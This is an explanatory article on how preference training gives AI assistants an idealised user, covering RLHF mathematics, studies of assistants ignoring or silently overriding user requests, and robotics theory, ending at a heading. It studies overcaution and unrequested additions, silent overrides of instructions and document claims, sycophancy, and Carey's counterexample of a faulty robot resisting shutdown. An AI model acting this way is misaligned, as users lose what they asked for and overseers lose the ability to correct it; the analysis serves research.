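# How preference-trained AI assistants treat users who differ from the user they were trained for

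## How training builds in a picture of the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. A model trained only to continue web pages makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, since many web pages do the same. Developers therefore train it further, and a large part of that work is preference training, which tunes the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer when they compare or score them. Researchers usually call the original version reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

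The people who compare an assistant's answers during training are rarely the people who will use it. Developers hire raters, adopt a formula for how people choose, and sometimes have one language model play the user while another learns to serve it. These substitutes give the assistant an idealised user. Actual users want other things, write in other styles, and tell the assistant when it has misunderstood them. Researchers have used theory, experiments with people, scripted tests and logs of real use to study whether the assistant then adapts, carries on regardless or substitutes its own judgement for the user's.

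A user might ask an assistant how to thaw a frozen chicken in time for dinner and add that two lines will do. But the assistant's training usually favored fuller answers.

### From comparisons to an assistant

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, is old but unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train it. In the first stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, the contractors wrote good answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

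Next, the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of those answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. For the chicken prompt, the contractor might see two lines about cold water, a paragraph, a numbered list, and a full page with a section on bacteria.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that contractors compare two outputs at a time, instead of scoring each one, because people are inconsistent when they give absolute scores. Lambert adds in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also points out that the winning answer only has to beat the alternatives shown. If all the sampled answers about the chicken are a page long, the ranking doesn't show whether two lines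 would have been better.

The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Suppose raters pick the full page over the two lines three times in four. The best fit then puts the page about 1.1 points ahead, because σ(1.1) is roughly 0.75. Only the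 gap has any meaning: adding five points to every score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

In the last stage the assistant answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case, with no human reading along. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is, in essence,

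r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

for a prompt x and an answer y. Here π is the assistant under training, π₀ is the model as the demonstrations left it, and λ sets the price of drifting away from π₀. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and an assistant that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. With a small λ, a three-to-one lean among raters can turn into a style that the assistant uses nearly every time.

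Developers have since produced many variants. One widely used variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), combines the last two steps by tuning the assistant directly on the comparisons, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) explains. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose.

### The raters, the formula and the simulated user

Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Muddled requests, the kind real users later have to clarify, were therefore less likely to enter the data. The researchers acknowledge that a contractor's reading could differ from the writer's intention, and the contractors couldn't see the setting in which anyone would read the answer. In the chicken case, the rater is paid to compare several answers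 side by side and isn't trying to cook dinner. A page of steps and warnings may look like better work than two lines. This is a guess about the rater's motive, but Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that preference data commonly passes on to models.

Some of the picture of the user comes from the developer's instructions rather than the raters' own taste. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors tended to prefer hedged answers and the reward model learned that preference. The resulting answer didn't suit a user who wanted to be told simply that the pumpkin would explode.

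The 40 training contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Yet when the researchers split them into five groups, reward models trained on four groups predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. A separate set of raters who had supplied no training data also liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the contractors did. This is decent evidence that one rater can stand in for another, but it has little bearing on whether a rater can stand in for a user, because the new raters came from the same vendors and were also judging strangers' requests.

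One possible fix is to ask users to judge answers to their own questions, and many products already collect thumbs up and thumbs down. Lambert notes a concern, prompted by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, that people who rate answers to their own prompts may reward the model for agreeing with them.

The formula brings in an idealised user of its own. Its general form includes a rationality parameter, β, for how reliably choices reflect what a person wants:

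P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

At β = 0, choices are random and carry no information; at very high β, the person always picks the answer they value more. The usual reward model leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to one. Using one is harmless in itself, since doubling β and halving all the scores gives the same predictions. But a single value has to cover every rater and every question, including a tired rater on a tax problem and a keen cook on poultry. The formula also treats mistakes as random deviations from a true preference. If raters consistently favour long answers because length looks diligent, the fitting procedure records that bias as something people want. The lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, which accompanies Lambert's book, adds that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the reward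 model reduces to one number.

The score r(x, y) takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the person asking. If the prompt includes the words "two lines", the reward model can take them into account, and preference training did make models better at following such requests. InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than plain GPT-3. But the score combines credit for completeness and credit for doing as asked in one number, so a long answer can still score higher where raters gave completeness more weight. Where raters with different tastes disagree, the single score has to be some compromise between them.

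Training an assistant on longer conversations requires someone to reply to it, and people are slow and expensive. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe how to train with a simulated user instead. One language model plays the user and receives a goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The assistant never sees the goal and has to work it out from the conversation, which lasts at most five exchanges. Two judge models that do see the goal then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward. Most simulated users in such work are ordinary assistant models instructed to role-play. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, observe that developers have optimised these models for exhaustive and well-structured responses, and they make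 more cooperative and orderly users than people do. The assistant gets practice only with the corrections that the simulated user makes. If a simulated user who wanted a short answer thanks the assistant for a full page and moves on, only the judges' scores can count the page as a mistake.

Judge models have also taken over much of the rating in ordinary preference training. According to Lambert, many teams skip human data altogether, and outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its Claude models critique and revise their own answers during training using a written constitution, instead of relying solely on human feedback. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says it plays a crucial role in that training. With methods like these, the idealised user is partly defined by the company's written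 account of what its users need. This account has one advantage over a rater's unspoken taste, because anyone can read it and object. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

### Ignoring, overriding and silent override

Suppose the assistant has sent its page about the chicken, and the user replies that it was too long and asks again for two lines. The assistant is *ignoring* the user if it sends another page as though it had never received the message. It is *overriding* the user if it registers the request but does something else. For example, it might acknowledge that the user wants a short answer, then go through all the steps anyway on the grounds that food safety matters. A *silent override* is one that the assistant does not tell the user about.

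Users notice a change in length more easily than a change in content. Suppose a user asks for a two-line note telling a housemate to take the chicken out of the freezer by noon or cook dinner alone tomorrow. The assistant writes two lines that turn the ultimatum into a friendly suggestion, and the user pins the note to the fridge without rereading it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tests for similar changes in office work, using lawful and clear instructions such as drafting payment terms that the parties have already negotiated. AlShikh sensibly holds that the model should write what the user requested, or else keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft.

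A model that ignores a request and one that silently overrides it can produce identical text. To tell them apart, a researcher needs some sign that the model registered the request, such as a mention in its written reasoning, wording that only makes sense as a response to the request, or a later admission. Written reasoning doesn't always contain such a sign. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents, some of which made false claims. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false and that the summary would flag it. In others, the model reasoned only about structure and style, yet altered the claim in its summary.

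In several other cases, the user doesn't get the two lines, but none of these headings applies. The assistant may refuse openly, saying that it cannot give safe instructions in so little space. The user may find that absurd, but knows the assistant has refused and can look elsewhere.

The assistant may instead be following a rule set by the operator, the business that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. A supermarket's recipe app, for example, might require a hygiene notice under every answer about poultry. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, usually with the operator's above the user's. OpenAI calls its ranking the Chain of Command. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a prompt for judge models that sets out a similar ranking. Under it, a user cannot override a developer-level rule, can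 override a user-level default by saying so, and can change a guideline through context or past habits. The hygiene notice would therefore stay even if the user asked the assistant to drop it. A model's general tendency to give full answers has no comparable protection unless the operator has asked for full answers. Users often cannot see the operator's instructions, so they may be unable to tell whether the assistant is obeying the operator or overriding their wishes on its own.

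When a model fails to follow an instruction, lack of ability is the hardest explanation for researchers to rule out. A model may try to write two lines and produce three. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT struggled to write summaries in a set number of sentences, and that it got worse as constraints were added. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark in which models carry out delegated tasks with software tools, addresses this by adding instructions about behaviour to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the model passed every check on the result and broke only an instruction. It could evidently do the task, but it is less certain that it could do so while following the instruction. Zahraei and colleagues use a tighter control. They give a model the same document twice, once with a claim that agrees with what the model otherwise treats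 as true and once with the opposite claim. If the model summarises the first version faithfully and distorts the second, it has shown that it can summarise.

### Corrections of preference and corrections of fact

The user with the chicken could also object to the first answer by claiming that raw chicken keeps perfectly well on the counter all day. When the user says the answer is too long, the assistant should shorten it, because the user is the authority on what they want. But the claim about the counter is false, and the assistant should not accept it. Giving way to a user who is wrong is called sycophancy, and preference training encourages that too. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a study of how far users can move a model from its preferred action, starts from the finding that training on human feedback pushes models towards compliance. The same training can thus draw an assistant towards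 the idealised user's taste for long answers and towards agreement with whoever is typing.

A bare figure for how often an assistant resists correction is therefore almost meaningless. An assistant that always gave way would get a perfect score on corrections of preference, but it would also endorse the chicken on the counter. Studies do not always separate corrections of preference from corrections of fact. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses logs of programmers working with AI agents, uses the label "default-driven override" when an agent's plausible default behaviour conflicts with a developer's explicit preference. In one of its examples, an agent added extra checks to a script that the developer wanted minimal, which is a matter of preference. In another, an agent refused to call an available AI model because its own knowledge was out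 of date. That dispute was about a fact, and the developer was right. Users will often be right about such facts, since they can see their own computer or kitchen and the assistant cannot.

Someone who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what the document claims, true or not. A model that silently corrects a false claim may be right about the world, but it hasn't done what the user asked. Zahraei and colleagues tested this situation and found that the results depended heavily on subject matter. On political, moral and other subjective material, where the models were not confident that a claim was true or false, every model that answered directly gave a faithful summary at least 86.6% of the time. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped to 30.7% on such material when the researchers told it to reason first. The models mostly made silent changes to claims they had strong grounds to judge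 false, so tests of this kind are a poor guide to how the same models would treat a simple request for a two-line response.

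## What theory predicts when the model of the user is wrong

When a user writes "shorter, please", the assistant has to weigh that request against what it already assumed about the user. Before chatbots were common, roboticists worked out the math of this problem for machines that people command or push by hand. They found that a machine can reason correctly and still ignore a person because it started with wrong assumptions about them. A separate body of theory, borrowed from the study of voting, covers training, where many raters' preferences are combined into a single score.

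### How many times a user has to ask

Both bodies of theory use the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to more than two actions, in which a person picks an action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value to them):

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(a′))

Here V(a) is the value of action a, β is the rationality parameter, and the sum is over all the actions available to the person.

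Suppose training has left an assistant 90% sure that any given user wants long answers, with a 10% chance that they want short ones. The user can ask for "shorter" or "more", and values the request that matches their wish at 1 and the other at 0. A user who wants short answers then asks for "shorter" e^β times as often as one who wants long answers and asks for it only by mistake. By Bayes' rule, each request for "shorter" multiplies the odds that the user wants short answers by e^β.

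At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7. The belief in "short" climbs from 0.10 to 0.23 after one request, 0.45 after two and 0.69 after three. An assistant that writes for the likelier kind of user therefore sends two more full pages before it gives in. At β = 3 the factor is about 20, and a single request is enough. The number of requests needed is the natural logarithm of the starting odds divided by β, rounded up:

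| Starting belief in "long" | Requests needed at β = 0.5 | At β = 1 | At β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 14 | 7 | 3 |

An assistant that starts out completely certain about the user never changes its view, because evidence multiplies the odds of the alternatives, and zero odds stay at zero. This is the clearest case of misspecification, in which the true user isn't among the users the assistant considers possible.

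The assistant's belief moves after each of the first two messages, but not enough to visibly change its replies, so a user who has to ask three times will think those messages went unread. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the assistant counts a missing safety warning as three times worse than an unwanted page, the odds that the user wants a short reply have to pass 3 instead of 1, and the user must ask a fourth time. The calculation also treats every repetition as independent evidence, though most people who write "I said two lines" would say that their first message had settled the matter.

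### When disobedience helps

A low β isn't always an insult to the user, since people do give orders that work against their own aims. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to carry it out. The person values actions according to a weighted sum of their features, such as speed or tidiness. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders. (Their β runs the other way, with high values for erratic people.)

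A robot with a correct model of the person provably does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. This is because it picks the action with the highest expected value given all the orders so far, and the action the person ordered is always one of the candidates. If the person ever errs, the robot has something to gain from disobeying. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gains, although erratic orders also slow its learning. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is the best choice.

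In this theorem, the person's own values are the standard, and the robot improves only on the choice of means. If a cook wants a safe dinner but says to leave the chicken on the counter, a robot that puts it in the fridge serves the cook better than one that obeys. The proof doesn't justify sending a page-long answer to someone who values brevity. But a robot can tell these cases apart only if it has the right account of what people value.

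Milli and colleagues then deliberately gave the robot a wrong model of the person, in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. When the model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included extra features the person didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. This is probably because a model with too few features offers few explanations for an odd order, so the robot attributes the order to human error. The results suggest that it is better to give the robot's model too many features than too few.

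If no set of values in the robot's model would make an action the best one, the robot will never perform it, however often the person asks. For example, an assistant's model of taste might have a single feature, length, which users either like or dislike. The best answer is then a full page for a user who likes length and two lines for one who dislikes it. A paragraph is never the best answer under this model, so a user who wants one can't get it.

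The effect of a wrong β depends on how the robot uses its evidence. A robot that weighs orders against a prior belief acts differently under a different β, as the table above illustrates. Milli and colleagues also considered a robot that drops the prior and adopts whichever values make the orders so far most probable. This robot acts the same whatever β it assumes. In the chicken example, a request for "shorter" is more likely to come from someone who wants short answers at any β above zero, so this assistant shortens its answer at once. Milli and colleagues proved that it obeys a first order whenever any other robot that infers values would. However, it also obeys mistaken orders that a good prior would have caught. They considered this tradeoff worthwhile while models of people are still poor.

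They used the same property to check for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and tracks how often its own inference would have led it to follow a first order. That rate should be close to 100%. If it isn't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot stays obedient.

### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

Milli's check needs several orders before it can give a result. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, tried to judge each correction as it arrives. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm that is carrying a cup because she wants the cup kept away from her body. The robot's model includes distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learning robot infers that she wants the cup nearer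 the table. It then carries the cup too low, and she has to correct that too.

Their remedy is to ask how efficient the push was. If she had wanted the cup lower, she could have pushed straight down. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about, compares it with the actual push u, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Little wasted effort gives a high estimate. A push that is mostly sideways gives a low one, and the robot takes this as a sign that the correction concerned something outside its model. The lower the estimate, the less the robot learns from the push. If it is certain that the push was irrelevant to the features it knows, it learns nothing.

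Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then tried the method on four household tasks with a real arm. In two of the tasks, they had to correct something that the robot's model left out. The cautious robot strayed significantly less from the intended behaviour than an ordinary learner in these tasks, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. In the other two, where the robot did know the relevant feature, there was no significant difference. At least with a dozen people and a handful of features, caution prevented false learning and had no measurable drawback, but the robot still didn't learn to stay away from the person.

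In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), the robot holds a joint belief about the person's goal and β. If none of the goals in its model explains the person's input, the belief settles on the lowest values of β. At β = 0 every goal makes the input equally likely, so the input doesn't change the robot's belief about goals and, in their words, "the robot ignores the human input". In one test, the robot received a computer-generated demonstration that was perfect for keeping a cup away from a person's body, a goal its model lacked. It spread its belief almost evenly over all the goals it had, at the lowest β, as it would for a random demonstration.

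The same estimate of β thus describes both someone who acts carelessly and someone who acts carefully in pursuit of a goal the machine doesn't model. A chat assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a user only wants to know how long a two-kilo chicken takes to thaw, and the assistant models only preferences about length. A page-long answer buries the thawing time, so the user asks for a shorter one. A two-line answer omits it, so the user asks for a longer one. If this happens again, the assistant has two requests for "shorter" and two for "longer", split evenly as random choices would be on average. Its best estimate of β is then zero, so it will give no weight to a fifth request.

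Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a person and a robot share a task, the robot could stop and ask what the person meant. If the robot is working alone and someone occasionally nudges it, it could dismiss the nudges it can't explain and carry on. Asking is far better for a user whose goal the robot doesn't model, because the answer may reveal the goal, whereas dismissing the nudges means ignoring the user by design.

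They also acknowledge a limit that grows as the model includes more hypotheses. A robot with many hypotheses can nearly always find one that fits a single correction fairly well, so it may mistake a goal outside its model for slight noise around a familiar one. Only a long series of corrections would reveal the error.

### Checks that share the fault

All these safeguards depend on the machine's own model of the user. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that this makes them unreliable exactly when people need them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to serve a person whose values it has to infer. Earlier theorems had suggested that such a machine would accept correction, even an order to shut down, because the order is evidence of what the person values. Carey pointed out that these theorems assume the machine draws correct conclusions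 from what it sees.

In his counterexample, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In one robot out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot computes +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 exceed 1. Learning more about the person doesn't help, because the robot miscalculates the action's value even when it has correctly identified which kind of person it serves. It ignores the shutdown order for the same reason. One game in twenty pairs a faulty robot with a person who stands to lose 50. These games lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2. If the designers hard-wire the robot to shut down on command, the person can secure an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation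 in which the button works if it can.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. A mild everyday example is the assistant that gives no initial weight to the user wanting "short". He also shows how a robot could pass Milli's trial period and still fail. If the robot can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, it could predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the worse action every time. Similarly, an assistant that couldn't distinguish an ultimatum to a housemate from a friendly suggestion would correctly predict that the user wants a two-line note about the chicken, but write the wrong kind of note.

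Carey recommends handling shutdown with a small, separately verified module that works even if everything else is faulty. This is harder to do for ordinary preferences, because engineers can hard-wire a response to one button but hardly to every way a user might want an answer to be different. *Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system reason to accept corrective instructions across all the plausible toy examples.

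### From an 80% majority to a million to one

The assistant's starting belief has to come from somewhere, and in preference training much of it comes from raters. Suppose 80% of them prefer a detailed answer about the chicken and 20% prefer two lines. The fitted score gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39. When the assistant trains against that score, with the usual penalty λ for drifting from the starting model π₀, the best policy has a simple form:

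π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

One rater in five preferred two lines to a page, so training multiplies the starting odds of a page against two lines by 4^(1/λ). If the starting model was equally likely to write either and λ is 0.1, the trained odds are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to one, and the assistant gives the short answer about once in a million replies.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which sets out this calculation, puts the usual range of λ at 0.01 to 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the assistant gives the reply that a 51% majority prefers 98% of the time. With λ at 1 and equal starting odds, it would match the raters and write a two-line reply one time in five. The distortion thus arises after the reward model has learned the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*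 (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and stresses that it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Collecting more comparisons would therefore not prevent it.

Real training runs stop well short of the theoretical optimum, so the million-to-one figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. There is some evidence that trained models move in that direction. When Slocum and colleagues tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, with DPO and asked it for stories about a doctor and a close relative, it frequently named the doctor Amelia, though probably few raters had insisted on that name.

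Amplifying the majority is sometimes right. If everyone wants the page and 20% of the raters clicked carelessly, the million-to-one assistant is right and the proportional one is wrong a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, perhaps mostly through random error. The comparisons alone can't show whether a dissenting vote is a mistake or reflects a different kind of user. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting anything, so an 80% majority is treated as unanimous.

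All this applies to each prompt separately, and stating a preference changes the prompt. Raters' votes on "How do I thaw a chicken?" can differ from their votes on "How do I thaw a chicken? Two lines, please." If 95% of raters prefer the two-line answer when the user asks for it, the same amplification favors that answer by 19^10 to one. If 60% still prefer a full page because it looks more thorough, the trained odds are about 58 to one against what the user asked for. The theory therefore predicts that preference-trained assistants will follow a given instruction almost always or almost never, depending on which answer even a narrow majority of raters preferred, not that they will generally disregard instructions.

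With more than two candidate answers, the fitted scores behave like a voting rule called the Borda count, which, as Halpern and colleagues explain, ranks each answer by how often it beats a rival drawn at random from the pool. Suppose 55% of raters rank a one-page answer first, a paragraph second and two lines last, while 45% rank the paragraph first, two lines second and the page last. The page beats each rival with 55% of the vote. The paragraph gets 45% against the page and 100% against two lines, so it has the highest average, 72.5%, and gets the top score. Borda favours answers that few people mind, and critics have long complained that these tend to be bland.

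The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. Adding nine near-copies of the page to that example gives a page the top score, even though no rater has changed their mind. This happens because most of the paragraph's comparisons are now against pages, and it narrowly loses those. A starting model that tends to write pages will produce such a pool.

### How much the average user can lose

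Comparisons can't confirm that a default that suits four users in five is a reasonable way to please people on average, because they record which answer a rater preferred but not how much it mattered. Suppose the page is worth 0.1 to 80% of users and two lines are worth nothing to them. The other 20% have a hungry family waiting, so two lines are worth 1 to them and the page nothing. At β = 5, the majority choose the page only 62% of the time, because the 0.1 difference is so small, while the minority choose two lines 99% of the time. The overall vote is a tie, even though two lines are worth 0.2 to the average user and the page only 0.08.

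Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned examples of this type into a general result. They say that standard training fits the preferences of a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons at once. They measure the damage by *distortion*, the highest average value that any policy could achieve divided by the average value that the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. With values on a scale from 0 to 1 and one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

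(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The proof uses many answers rather than two so that a method can't find the valuable one by luck.

More reliable raters make matters worse, even though a high β helped the single user get a shorter answer. Raters' hesitation shows how much they care, and at high β they don't hesitate. A perfectly reliable rater chooses the page whether it is slightly or vastly better.

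Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. It looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time in direct comparison with those of any other policy, without assigning scores to answers. Standard RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially.

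That exponential case depends on an unusual setup, as a numerical example shows. Raters mostly see comparisons against an excellent answer C, written by another model. The penalty keeps the assistant from producing C, so it can give only A, which is worth 0.2 to nearly everyone, or B, which is worth 1 to 2.5% of users and nothing to the rest. Both lose to C almost every time. But at β = 5, B beats C slightly more often than A does, about 3.1% of the time against 3.0%, because of the few users who value it. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training shifts the assistant towards B, which lowers the average value from about 0.2 to 0.025. At β = 10, a similar example with a minority of one user in 5,000 reduces the average value by a factor of 500.

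Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 reply with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model tends to write. The paper analyses RLHF with a cap on the scores and finds that, in a representative setting, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β · B. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If some answers are a thousand times more common in the data, B is about 7. If the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

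The reply rules out the most alarming result but not the basic one, because the lower bound applies to every method that uses only one comparison per person. It also gives developers a reason to check which model wrote the answers that people compared. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers from the model they were helping to train, which keeps the mismatch small, but a developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers may create a large one. Distortion in actual populations is probably lower than in the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) found that, in simulations based on people's ratings of four coffees, a single policy from Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28 on average.

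Even a distortion of 1 does not guarantee that the user who wanted two lines will get them. Distortion is about averages, so an assistant can reach 1 while giving a fifth of its users the wrong answer every time, provided the other four fifths gain enough.

### What the models leave out about language models

In the pooled calculations, every user gets the same mixture of answers to a given prompt. Brodkey and colleagues point out that deployed assistants often have information about the user from custom instructions, settings and memory of past conversations. If half of all users value only a page-long answer and the other half only a two-line one, no single mixture can satisfy more than half of them on average, while an assistant that can distinguish the two groups can satisfy everyone. Developers can also train separate reward models for different users. The million-to-one odds therefore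 apply to an assistant that has no information about the user beyond the question.

The theorems about voting also assume that the reward model can score each answer independently. A real reward model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, and it has to generalise to prompts, answers and people that were not in its training data. Generalising can help a user with an unusual request, if the model has learned from other prompts that people like to get what they ask for. It can also do harm that no voting rule would. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model may score an answer below one that every rater liked less, because fitting the model gives priority to other comparisons.

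The robots in the work of Milli and Bobu have an explicit list of things a person might want, along with a number, β, for how far to trust the person. Developers of a language model don't write such a list, and nobody can inspect the model to find its β. But users can correct a language model in words, which is its great advantage over a robot arm. "Keep the cup away from me" names the missing feature, which a push can't do. An assistant is therefore more likely to give the concept of a two-line answer too little weight than to lack it. Bobu's method was designed to detect missing concepts, so it would be of little use for fixing a wrong weight.

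Milli and colleagues also concede that humans aren't truly "noisily rational", the term for someone who follows the formula. Game experiments with human partners have tested that assumption. The simulated person in Milli's model also gives each order regardless of whether the robot carried out the last one, and the robot never explains itself, so the model can't distinguish an open override from a silent one. A real user who has asked twice for a shorter answer and still received long ones may rephrase the request, complain or close the window. In the worked example at β = 1, if the user quits at that point, the assistant remains at 0.45 and still favours the long answer.

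## Experiments with game-playing partners

Retraining a commercial assistant around a different idealised user, with everything else unchanged, would be very expensive, but a similar experiment in a small computer game is cheap. Researchers can train two agents (programs that choose moves), each with a different kind of partner, then give both the same task with human partners. Apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the training partner.

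These experiments need a cooperative game. Programs that practised only against copies of themselves have beaten experts at Go and StarCraft, even though people don't play like the copies. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain that an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps the program. In their competitive example, a program that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In their cooperative example, the program chooses a branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, but they get 1 because the human takes a wrong turn.

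Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study this, and it has become the standard test. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area, which earns them 20 points. They can easily block each other, and in one kitchen neither can finish a soup alone.

Unlike preference-trained chat assistants, the agents learned by trial and error to raise a game score, without any training on human preferences. Their partners also couldn't speak to them, so a person who wanted something else could only show it by moving around the kitchen.

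### Partners who play like the agent

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, where each practised with a copy of itself, and others in groups of three that practised together. They trained a further set with a simple program that imitated human play, fitted to recordings of people playing in pairs. They had about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They used half to build this training partner and the other half to build a separate imitation that stood in for people during testing.

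The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies and far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match a program that only copied human moves. Agents trained with that program did much better, though still not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

The researchers also tested a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks and recalculated it after every move. This amounts to modeling the partner with a very high β. The planner's score fell sharply with the stand-in, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving as efficiently as possible, and people are much slower. Recalculating didn't help, since each new plan was still built for a perfect partner.

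Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained on human play outscored both other types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Their overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than it had been with the stand-in. In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of people.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapt, which the stand-in couldn't do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved as if everyone went in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave up. In a cramped kitchen, the agents always carried soup along the same route, even with someone standing in it, so people learned to stay clear. The agent's final score therefore depends partly on how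 much the person adjusted to it.

The researchers also removed 41 games before the main analysis. Some were broken, but in many the person watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those 41 games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Dropping them is reasonable when measuring teamwork, but the players who watched or obstructed the agent were the ones whose goals differed most from the goal the agents assumed.

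### Stubborn or lost

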